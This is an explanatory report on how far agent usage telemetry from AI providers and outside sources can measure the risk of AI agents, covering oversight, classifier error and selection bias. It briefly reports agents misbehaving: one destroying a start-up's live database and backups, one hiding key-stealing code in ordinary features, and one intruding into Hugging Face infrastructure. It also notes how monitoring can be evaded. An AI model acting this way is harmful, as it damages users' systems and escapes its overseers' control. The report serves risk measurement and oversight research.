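# What Deployment Telemetry Can and Cannot Reveal About AI Agent Risk

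## What agent telemetry records and what risk means

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. Companies that supply agents automatically record this activity while people use the agents for real work, and some publish statistics computed from those records. Deployment telemetry consists of both the records and the statistics. It is one of the few sources of evidence on what agents do outside laboratory tests.

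Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published three such statistics in February 2026 in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. In a sample of about a million requests by agents to use a tool, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the requests, and only 0.8% appeared to be for irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Claude classified each request from the surrounding text.

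These figures alone cannot show whether agents are safe, because they only count actions. Estimating risk also requires knowing how often actions go wrong, how often safeguards miss the errors, and how much harm the missed errors cause. Anthropic calls the figures reassuring but adds that averages can hide the riskiest deployments.

### One task and its records

A developer at an online shop might tell a coding agent that the checkout page rejects valid postcodes, and ask it to fix the bug and deploy the fix. The agent consists of a model and a program around it, and the model usually cannot run anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Each such request is a tool call. The customer's software carries out the operation, except for a few tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's own servers.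 The result then goes back to the model, which chooses its next step.

The job might take twelve calls: three to search and read files, three to edit them, four to run tests, one to save the change in the project's history and one to deploy it. All twelve can happen in a single turn, which lasts from when the agent starts work to when it stops because it has finished, has a question or is interrupted. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasted around 45 seconds in early 2026, and one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. If the developer then asks for another change, a new turn begins, and the linked turns form a session.

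Eleven of the twelve calls touch only the developer's copy of the code, but the twelfth changes the shop that customers use. One-twelfth of this work is therefore consequential if we count by calls, and all of it is if we count by sessions.

Three parties can keep a record of that twelfth call:

| Party | What it can record | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The request to deploy, the conversation before it, the result that the customer's software returns, the customer's account | Proof that the command had a real effect; any review outside the conversation |
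| Company that built the agent | The session, each tool call, each decision to accept or reject a call, how long the call took | Whether anyone read the command before accepting it; later effects on other systems |
| Owner of the affected system (here, the firm that hosts the shop) | The login, the incoming requests, the changes to data, any outage | The model, session and provider account behind the requests; often, whether an agent or a person acted |

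One company can hold two of these positions. Anthropic supplies both the model and the agent when a developer uses Claude Code, so it can follow the work from start to finish. It sees much less of the agent traffic that arrives through its API, which customers use to connect their own software to the model. Each API request includes the conversation so far, so Anthropic can see what came before it. But Anthropic had no reliable way to join separate requests into sessions, so it could not reconstruct how individual actions fit together. It also could not tell real actions from tests. It suspected that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security tests, and it could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever took place.

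The company that built the agent can keep much more. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a manual for organisations collecting records from Claude Code, lists identifiers that tie every tool call to the user's prompt and the session, along with the source of each permission decision. Unless an administrator turns on extra detail, the export leaves out the text of prompts and commands, so the shop's log would show that a shell command ran and for how long, but not which command it was. The record also does not distinguish calls that a standing rule allowed from calls to tools that are inherently safe, because it labels the source of both decisions "config".

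The owner of the affected system has difficulty knowing who acted. Agents often work under a person's login, and *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that every downstream log then looks exactly as if the person had acted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the same problem and recommends credentials that name both the person and the agent.

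The owner of a system has even less information when the agent belongs to a stranger. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that an autonomous agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company detected the intrusion and began to reconstruct it, but nothing in the attack traffic gave it a standard way to identify OpenAI as the source, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had separately noticed odd activity in one of its evaluations, and the source was identified only when the two investigations were connected. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes that an authorised investigator plant a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, then ask the provider to search its logs for that phrase within a narrow window of time. The method requires logs that tie each call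 to a session and an account. If a provider cannot reconstruct sessions, the search might identify only the account.

Some facts don't appear in any party's logs. No one records what the developer looked at before pressing "yes", and if the new code turns away some customers, the lost sales show up in the shop's sales figures. Slow harms are even harder to detect. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff over a long period. A bias in its choices might become apparent only when someone compares hiring across many companies, perhaps after the agent has gone out of use, so its logs would have to be kept that long.

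Outsiders can see very little of this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that incident investigators need activity logs, system documentation and details of the system's tools. Existing incident databases rely largely on public information, which usually excludes the model's written reasoning and other sensitive material.

### Risk as a product of four terms

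Measuring risk requires first defining harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose wording Ezell and colleagues adopt, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Most tool calls are neither incidents nor hazards.

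For one kind of failure over a given period, a simple formula is enough:

**Expected loss = exposure × chance of failure × chance that safeguards miss it × average loss**

Exposure is the number of opportunities for the failure, such as deployments in a month, and the chance of failure is per opportunity. The third term is the share of failures that get past every safeguard, and the fourth is the average cost of those that do. In a hypothetical month with 100,000 deployments, one in every thousand has a serious fault, safeguards miss a fifth of the faults, and each missed fault costs $10,000. The expected loss for that month is $200,000.

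Usage statistics mostly inform the first term. They show where agents work (software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample) and how often an agent is in a position to do something irreversible. Even a share of 0.8% comes to about 8,000 calls in that sample, and the exposure of the whole service is that share multiplied by all of its traffic.

Telemetry provides almost no information about the chance of failure. Claude Code's export marks each tool call as a success or a failure, but success only means that the tool ran without an error, so a command that runs as written and deletes the wrong database counts as a success. Evidence that agents usually finish their work is not enough either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) notes that one completed run can prove a task feasible while revealing little about rare, serious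 failures. It also notes that if each run succeeds with probability *p* and errors are independent, the probability that *k* runs in a row all succeed is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. An agent that is right 99% of the time would therefore have about a 37% chance of completing a hundred runs without a mistake.

The figures of 80% and 73% show that a safeguard or a person seems to be present. They are relevant to the third term of the formula but don't measure it, because that term is the share of failures the safeguard or person would miss. Zhu and Cai warn against a similar mistake, treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

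As for average loss, Claude scored each call in the sample for risk from 1 to 10. Anthropic treats these scores as useful for comparing actions, not as absolute measurements. They cannot be converted into money, injuries or hours of lost service.

### Severity, scrutiny and danger

Readers can misread the headline figures in three ways, and the first is to take "irreversible" to mean "severe". Nobody can unsend an email, but one with a typing error does far less harm than one containing the company's customer list. A severe action can also turn out to be reversible, as happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in a single call, and a 30-hour outage followed, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database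 in nine seconds*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports the founder's complaint that Railway, the hosting company, required no confirmation for the deletion and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data. Days later it restored the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported.

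So the deletion was severe but turned out to be reversible, although the outage was not. Railway's storage made it reversible, and a classifier reading the agent's conversation would have had little chance of assessing that storage. Using a single scale for harm can further blur the difference between severity and reversibility. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates harm from 0, for a fully reversible local action, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, with 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The PocketOS deletion might plausibly have scored 10 on the day and 7 a few days later.

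Likewise, a person can approve a command without examining it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers caught it. In the other 910 cases, an ordinary log would contain a person's approval and no sign of a problem.

The third substitution is treating autonomy as danger. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without the user's involvement, and treats it as a choice separate from the agent's capability. Anthropic's scores show that autonomy and risk can diverge. Automated checks that a system was still running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while requests to move containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals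 in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications, the last step of the postcode job, scored 4.8 for autonomy, near the middle, and 3.6 for risk, which is fairly high in a sample where most actions scored low.

### How a low average can hide a likely disaster

Suppose a million calls consist of 990,000 edits to local files and 10,000 changes to live systems. A missed failure costs $10 in the first group and $100,000 in the second. One call in a thousand fails in either group, and safeguards miss 10% of the failures among the edits and 50% among the live changes. The expected loss is $990 from the edits and $500,000 from the live changes, so 1% of the calls account for nearly all of the expected loss. An analyst who averaged each term over all million calls and multiplied the averages would get about $105,000, roughly a fifth of the true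 figure, because the costliest actions also have the weakest safeguards.

The numbers are invented, but there is some evidence for such a pattern. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. This only suggests that the terms are correlated, because complexity is not the same as potential harm and a person's presence is a poor measure of scrutiny. Still, it is reason enough to doubt the method of multiplying overall averages.

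The number of calls also matters, especially when harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few events account for much of the total. If each call independently had a one in 100 million chance of ending in catastrophe, a random sample of a million calls would have about a 1% chance of containing a catastrophe, and its average risk score would look excellent. Over 500 million calls with the same risk per call, the chance of at least one catastrophe would exceed 99%.

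This report reviews the evidence on the four terms, starting with the statistics that providers publish, the outside sources that fill some of their gaps, and the privacy methods that limit what anyone can see. It then covers experiments on human approval, the statistics of rare events, attempts to forecast misbehaviour from recorded use, monitored runs and incident reports, and studies of precursors (events that would have become accidents if further safeguards had failed) in other industries.

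## Aggregate statistics published by AI providers

Among the large usage studies that AI companies published in 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's February 2026 study deals most directly with risk. Anthropic analysed a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls from its public API, as well as whole Claude Code sessions, all from late 2025 and early 2026. The API calls come from thousands of customers in many industries, while the Claude Code sessions are nearly all programming.

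To classify each API call, Claude read the customer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point, then judged how complex the task was and whether a person was involved. It also scored the call for risk and autonomy. A risk score of 1 means the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high one means it seems to be operating independently. Anthropic didn't set rigid criteria for each level because it wanted Claude to weigh considerations that nobody had anticipated. The scores are therefore meaningful only relative to one another.

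Claude could also answer "not inferable". Privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the customer data, so they checked Claude's judgements against internal data where they could.

### Longer turns and looser supervision

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn duration in Claude Code, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th barely changed. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. Regular users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work, and the product was also improving.

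After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled. A high percentile of turn length can fall because the mix of users changes, even if no one changes their habits. Suppose one in 500 turns by experienced users runs past 45 minutes and no beginner's turn does. If the two groups supply equal numbers of turns, one turn in 1,000 passes 45 minutes, but that drops to one in 1,500 if beginners supply two-thirds of the turns.

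Other companies' data also show a long tail. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells engineering analytics, reports a median Claude Code session of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes, although it measures sessions rather than turns, which Anthropic measures. The code editor Zed publishes weekly turn times for several agents in *Agent Metrics*, but only up to the 90th percentile. With a similar cut-off, Anthropic would have missed almost all of the change it found.

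Duration is a rough measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same work sooner, and an agent that divides a job among several copies of itself gets more done per minute. Anthropic compares its turn lengths with an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. From this, Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. It acknowledges that the two numbers measure different things, since METR's is the time a person would need and its own is the time the agent ran. METR's tests also had no real-world consequences, so the gap cannot show how much more autonomy would be safe. If the overhang is real, exposure to risk could grow quickly without any new model.

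Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which removes the approval prompts, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

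Other interpretations also fit the data. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start. An interruption also doesn't always mean that someone caught a mistake. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections; in 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or excessive; and in 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone.

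Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In February Anthropic cautioned that Claude might be stopping at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the user reviews a plan before any work begins, might affect the rate. Anthropic's later policy post, *Trustworthy agents in practice*, presents the same result as an indication of the effect of training Claude to pause in ambiguous situations. The usage data do not compare Claude with a model that lacked this training, so they cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the product's features.

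### Human involvement and risk scores

The figure for human involvement is known to be biased upward. Anthropic checked a set of classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but sometimes reported a person where there was none. Human text in the conversation can cause this error. For example, a customer's software might ask Claude to moderate a post whose writer is not directing the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds. If, hypothetically, Claude wrongly reported a person in a fifth of the calls that had none, the true share behind the reported 73% would be about 66%.

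Human involvement falls from 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The same classifier errors may account for part of this gap if automated jobs like message moderation mostly count as simple. Anthropic suggests two other causes: approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give the agent more independence.

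These upper bounds apply only to what the conversation shows. That excludes any later review by a customer's staff and may exclude restrictions on what the agent can do. The finding that 80% of calls come from agents with some safeguard could therefore understate how common safeguards are, even though Anthropic expects it to overstate direct human oversight.

Anthropic published the risk scores as averages over clusters of similar calls, leaving out clusters with too few calls or customers. In the riskiest cluster it lists, the agent hid code for stealing access keys inside ordinary-looking software features. That cluster averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk, and autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2.

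A cluster with a low average can still contain dangerous calls. If 990 of a cluster's 1,000 calls score 1 and the other ten score 10, the average is 1.09, and the cluster would appear among the safest on Anthropic's chart. The scale ends at "substantial harm", so a 10 could mean a costly outage or a disaster.

The high averages may overstate real danger, since many of the riskiest clusters are probably security tests. Removing the tests would probably lower the scores of the worst clusters, but it would not reveal any dangerous calls in clusters with low averages.

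### From calls to sessions

The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is a share of calls, and people usually want to know about whole jobs. If every call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a session of 100 calls contained at least one would be

**1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup> ≈ 55%**

Many sessions are shorter than that. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns and that each prompt leads to around ten actions on average, sometimes over 100. At 0.8% per call, a session of 40 calls would have a 27% chance of including at least one irreversible call. The 0.8% rate comes from the API rather than Claude Code, so this estimate only indicates the rough scale.

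Calls within a session are not independent, so the share of calls that are irreversible is a poor guide to the share of sessions that contain one. If every session had exactly 100 calls, a 0.8% share would mean an average of 0.8 irreversible calls per session. The share of sessions with at least one could then be anywhere from 0.8%, if those calls filled entire sessions, to 80%, if no session had more than one. Real work includes both patterns. A coding agent might deploy once at the end of each job, whereas an agent working through a mailing list might do little except send emails.

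Clustering also changes the size of a failure. Suppose an agent sends 100 emails per session and each has a 1% chance of containing a serious error. If the errors are independent, the average session produces one bad email. If all the emails in a session come from a single template that has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average is the same, but all 100 emails are bad in about one session out of 100 and none are bad in the rest.

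Session length also affects these statistics. Anthropic warns that because it sampled individual calls, its data overrepresent agents that make many calls in a row, such as coding agents that edit file after file. If 96 coding sessions of 200 calls each contain no irreversible actions, and 160 customer-service sessions of five calls each contain one, an email to a customer, then 160 of the 20,000 calls (0.8%) are irreversible. Yet 62.5% of the sessions contain an irreversible action.

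The choice of unit can greatly change a statistic. In SyFI's *TraceLab*, a collection of coding-agent records at the University of Washington, tool calls lasting over a minute make up 3.4% of calls but 83.6% of the time spent on tools. Running time does not measure harm, but harm could be at least as concentrated in a small share of calls.

### How classifier errors change a small share

Even as a share of calls, 0.8% is what Claude reported, and the true share depends on Claude's errors. Sensitivity is the share of irreversible calls that the classifier labels as irreversible. Specificity is the share of reversible calls that it correctly labels as reversible. The observed share combines the true cases that the classifier catches with its false alarms:

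**observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)**

Solving for the true share gives

**true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

The table applies this to a million calls, of which the classifier labels 8,000 as irreversible. The error rates are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic.

| | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 99.5% | Sensitivity 40%, specificity 99.9% |
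|---|---|---|
| Irreversible calls caught | 3,019 | 7,018 |
| False alarms | 4,981 | 982 |
| Irreversible calls missed | 755 | 10,526 |
| True share | 0.38% | 1.75% |

A classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity would be wrong about most of the 8,000 calls it labeled irreversible. One with 40% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would be right about most of them but would miss more irreversible calls than it found. Both would classify roughly 99% of all calls correctly, yet the true share of irreversible calls is more than four times as high in the second case as in the first.

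A bigger sample would not fix this. If the calls in Anthropic's sample were independent, random variation would put the observed share between about 0.78% and 0.82%, a much narrower range than the one in the table. Specificity matters especially because so many calls are reversible. At a specificity of 99.2%, false alarms would produce an observed share of 0.8% even if no call were irreversible.

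It is hard to guess whether classifiers overcount or undercount irreversible actions. A command to run a script may not show that the script emails customers, so a classifier reading the conversation could miss the irreversible step. It could also label a deletion as irreversible because the conversation doesn't mention a backup. PocketOS's hosting company had trouble for days determining whether a deletion from its own storage could be reversed.

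### Comparable figures from Perplexity and OpenAI

Perplexity, an AI search company, counted user requests instead of tool calls. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser from July to October 2025. They counted a request as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application such as email, so a plain web search did not qualify. They had a model classify all the agentic requests of 100,000 randomly chosen users of the agent. Productivity work made up 36% of the requests, and learning and research 21%.

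The study has no measure of risk, but its breakdown of tasks includes several that are hard to take back:

| Task | Share of agentic requests |
|---|---|
| Complete job applications | 2.31% |
| Send social media or text messages | 1.39% |
| Send professional connection requests or messages | 1.12% |
| Send emails | 0.55% |
| Book flights or other transport | 0.26% |
| Buy services | 0.21% |
| Buy or sell stocks | 0.18% |
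| Book lodging | 0.10% |
| Book restaurants | 0.09% |

Each request belongs to only one subtopic, and these tasks all come from different subtopics, so their shares can be added to give a total of about 6.2%. This total excludes purchases of goods, which fell below the study's reporting cut-off and would add less than half a percentage point.

This total is nearly eight times Anthropic's 0.8%, but the two may describe similar behaviour. If an average request took eight steps in the browser and each of these tasks had one irreversible step, the irreversible steps in 6.2% of requests would make up about 0.8% of all steps. The choice of tasks is also debatable, because a restaurant booking is usually easy to cancel. The labels describe what users asked for, so they include bookings that the agent failed to make.

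The smallest shares are the least certain. Yang and colleagues compared the classifier's task labels with those in a reference set of 1,000 requests, and they agreed 81% of the time. If the reference set was a random sample, it would have contained about two requests to trade stocks, too few to show how well the classifier recognises them.

Safeguards also differ between products. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Comet proceeds without approval once the user has started a task, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations. A purchase made through either agent would count the same in a table of tasks, even though the ChatGPT Agent user had an extra chance to stop a mistake. Yang and colleagues suggest that high-stakes or irreversible tasks might need exceptionally reliable agents and more human supervision, but their data do not show how much supervision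 users provided.

Even within one company, the amount of work done per request can change. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared two other Perplexity products on matched tasks and found that the more autonomous one did substantially more work for the user. Request counts can therefore stay steady while the number of actions grows.

OpenAI's figures cover the size of the work and how much of it runs at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) examines Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, using a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

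The share of users who ever make a large request can rise simply because people send more requests. If 1% of requests were large, a person who sent ten in a month would have about a 10% chance of sending at least one large request, and a person who sent 50 would have about a 40% chance. Requests may well have become more ambitious, but this measure exaggerates how common large ones are.

Johnston and colleagues also measured how many agents people ran at the same time. During one week in June 2026, about two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran more than one agent at once. Inside OpenAI, 28.6% of users ran five or more at once at some point that week. Employees at the 99th percentile accumulated about 71 hours of agent work per day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. OpenAI staff are far from typical, as the researchers point out, but their habits may indicate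 how others will use agents in the future.

A person cannot watch five agents as closely as one. How much this matters depends on what the agents can access. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, reports that there is limited research on which environments agents access and whether those environments are constrained.

### The case for publishing usage figures

Anthropic argues that usage data can reveal things that pre-release tests cannot. Those tests measure what a model can do in a controlled setting, but an agent's autonomy in practice also depends on the product and the user. The growth in long turns supports this argument, because it continued smoothly between model releases and a company that only tested new models would have missed it.

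Usage data can also reveal applications that nobody thought to test. Anthropic's clusters included moving reactive chemicals in laboratories, retrieving patient records and responding to fire emergencies. Some of these may have been simulations, but even a simulation suggests that a customer is considering using the system that way. A developer that finds such a cluster can design a test for it and ask the customers what safeguards they have.

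Anthropic also concludes that rules should not require a person to approve every action. It argues that experienced users move towards monitoring and that what matters is whether people can intervene effectively. The usage data show this shift in behaviour, but the study did not compare the harm that followed from monitoring and from approval, so it does not establish that monitoring prevents more harm. In its later post, Anthropic argues more modestly that policymakers will understand agent use better if more developers publish such evidence.

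These statistics are best used to track trends, which can be informative even when the levels are wrong. If the classifier is better than chance and its error rates stay constant, a rise in the observed share means that the true share has risen too. Suppose the observed share of irreversible calls rose from 0.8% to 1.0%. The true share would have risen from 0.38% to 0.63% if the classifier had 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, and from 1.75% to 2.26% if it had 40% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

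In its June study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%. The second category includes deploying and configuring software and running data pipelines. This work is more likely to affect live systems than repairs to a developer's own copy of the code, so the potential for harm in an average session probably grew.

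Anthropic could check some of the labels in that study against automatic records. Over 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. The study covers only interactive use, and Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity.

The study also comes closer than the February one to measuring how often agents fail. A session counted as a "verified success" if the classifier judged that the user had achieved the goal and found at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved code changes. Apparent novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise. But most of the remaining sessions were at least partly successful, and a failed session may do no harm. Code from a verified success can still cause damage later, and Anthropic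 could not observe what happened to the code after a session ended.

Comparisons over time also require a stable classifier. Providers replace their models often, and a newer model may classify the same call differently. A provider that changes its classifier can run the old and new versions on the same calls to see how much of an apparent trend comes from the change.

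## What provider data leave out and what outside sources add

Even with a perfect classifier, a provider could describe only the traffic that it can see and chooses to analyse. Suppose it analyses 80% of all agent traffic and finds that 0.8% of those calls are irreversible. The share across all traffic is then

**overall share = 0.8 × 0.8% + 0.2 × share in the unseen traffic**

The overall share of irreversible calls could range from 0.64%, if no unseen call is irreversible, to 20.64%, if they all are. Neither extreme is plausible, but if even 4% of unseen calls were irreversible, the overall share would rise to 1.44%. Sampling more of the visible traffic would not narrow the range. The true share depends on how the missing traffic differs from the visible traffic, which depends on why it is missing.

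### Who is missing

Anthropic's February study covers only Claude, and people use other companies' agents for a different mix of work. *How are AI agents used?* collects figures from earlier studies. Computer and mathematical work made up 52% of use on Anthropic's API and 30% of requests to Perplexity's Comet. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many providers, programming accounted for 58% of the text processed. It is unknown whether the Claude data overstate or understate the risk of agents in general. Office work involves more messages and purchases that are hard to undo than coding does, but a coding agent may have access to a live database. Models also differ in how often they fail.

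A provider might not hold the records of how customers use its own models. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed version on Google Cloud, the cloud company processes the data, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can run on a user's own machines. Agents run this way send no records to a provider, so provider data understate total exposure. It is unknown whether the data also understate the risk per action. Such an agent could be riskier because it runs without a provider's monitoring and its user can train away the model's refusals. It could also be less risky because it may be less capable and may spend most of its time in a test environment.

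Other customers have zero-retention agreements with their provider. Under such an agreement, Anthropic does not store prompts or responses after replying, but it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. In June 2026 it began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work.

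Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found that requirement difficult. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative in which customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and warnings go to their own staff. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers about the design, including every US bank that regulators consider systemically important worldwide. OpenAI's version requires customer-controlled storage. OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

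Customers who insist on such terms probably include many that could lose a great deal from one bad action, so leaving them out probably makes the average loss look smaller than it is. But a customer such as a bank may also restrict its agents more tightly and review the agents' work more carefully, so the effect on expected loss is unknown.

Provider data also leave out people who don't consent to sharing. OpenAI excludes business and API customers from data sharing unless they opt in, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data. Anthropic keeps a consumer's Claude Code data for five years if they allow it to be used for model improvement and for 30 days otherwise, so a study of slow-developing harm would have to rely mostly on people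 who agreed. The direction of this bias is also unknown. Some people refuse because their work is sensitive, which would make the missing sessions riskier than average, while others refuse because they are careful, and their sessions may be safer.

Sampling by call gives heavy users extra weight, so the 0.8% figure is probably too low for the typical deployment. But that weighting is correct for estimating the total number of irreversible calls, since every call is an opportunity for failure. Anthropic's June study of Claude Code excludes non-interactive runs, such as those started by a script, so it probably overstates how closely people supervise agents.

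Malicious users have a reason to avoid providers that keep and inspect records, so provider data probably understate misuse. The data can also make monitoring look more effective than it is. If a provider tightens its monitoring and 600 of 1,000 attackers move to privately run models, the provider's count falls by 60% even though the total number of attackers has not changed. Attackers who stay may be hard to recognise, because some use stolen customer credentials or spread one operation over several accounts. Flagged sessions are also a biased sample, since monitors mostly catch the kinds of misbehaviour their designers expected.

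### When a growing user base hides a trend

Selection can also change over time. While the longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length, the median hardly moved. Anthropic considers this normal for a fast-growing product, because new users are less experienced and give the agent less freedom. A hypothetical service shows how well growth can hide a change in behaviour:

| | First month | Sixth month |
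|---|---|---|
| Sessions by experienced users | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of these without supervision | 40% | 70% |
| Sessions by new users | 5,000 | 24,000 |
| Share of these without supervision | 20% | 20% |
| **Share of all sessions without supervision** | **30%** | **30%** |
| Number of sessions without supervision | 3,000 | 9,000 |

The overall share of unsupervised sessions stays at 30%, although experienced users now leave the agent alone in 70% of their sessions and the number of unsupervised sessions has tripled. An analyst can correct for the changing mix of users by applying the sixth-month rates to the original mix, in which each group accounted for half of the sessions. The share in the sixth month would then be 45%.

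An average can improve while the danger grows. Suppose half of the experienced users' unsupervised sessions touch live systems, compared with 5% of the new users'. Unsupervised sessions on live systems then rise from 1,050 to 2,340, but their share of all sessions falls from 10.5% to 7.8%.

Following the same people over time avoids this dilution, but it creates another selection effect. Someone whose agent deletes a week's work may stop using it, so the people who reach several hundred sessions are partly those for whom nothing went badly wrong. Providers also change their methods. Anthropic (2026) revised the sampling and classification for its Economic Index, a series of reports on AI use, because chat transcripts no longer fully captured what people did with Claude.

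### Counting tools instead of calls

Outside researchers can avoid relying on one provider by studying the tools that agents could use. *How are AI agents used?*, a March 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, takes this approach with tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools.

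The researchers searched GitHub, where developers share code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, which users give to mark their interest. They added servers from Smithery, a public registry. They then removed duplicates, unstarred projects and entries that Claude classified as not being real servers. Of 73,338 candidates, 19,388 servers remained, containing 177,436 tools.

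Claude then sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools fetch or read data, reasoning tools analyse it or make plans, and action tools change something outside the model. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools without seeing Claude's answers, and they agreed with Claude 81% of the time.

| Type of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
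|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Search the internet | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Work through a biomedical research question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Send cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

The download figures come from NPM and PyPI, public libraries of JavaScript and Python software, and cover 3,854 of the servers. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because developers adopted general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Among tools published by registered companies, action tools' share rose from 21% to 71%.

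A download shows that someone installed a server but doesn't show whether an agent used it. The study counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool for reading web pages and nine for clicking and typing, every installation adds nine action uses, even if the agent only reads. Some of the rise in action tools could therefore reflect how developers package them. Thirteen servers also account for 79% of the NPM downloads, so misclassifying one popular server could noticeably change the trend.

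The counts leave out some use, including tools that companies build for themselves and servers that run remotely. They may also overstate other use, since a firm that sets up a fresh machine for each job may download the same server every time. The researchers caution that the data might mostly reflect which tools developers are trying out.

Even a complete count of uses would not show what agents did, because an agent can use the same browser tool to open a news article or approve a bank transfer. To estimate the stakes, the researchers linked each tool to an occupation and used a US Department of Labor survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation. The resulting score reflects the stakes of the occupation, not of what the tool does. Medical tools, for example, score high because medicine does, although the ones in the study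 process images and do not authorise prescriptions.

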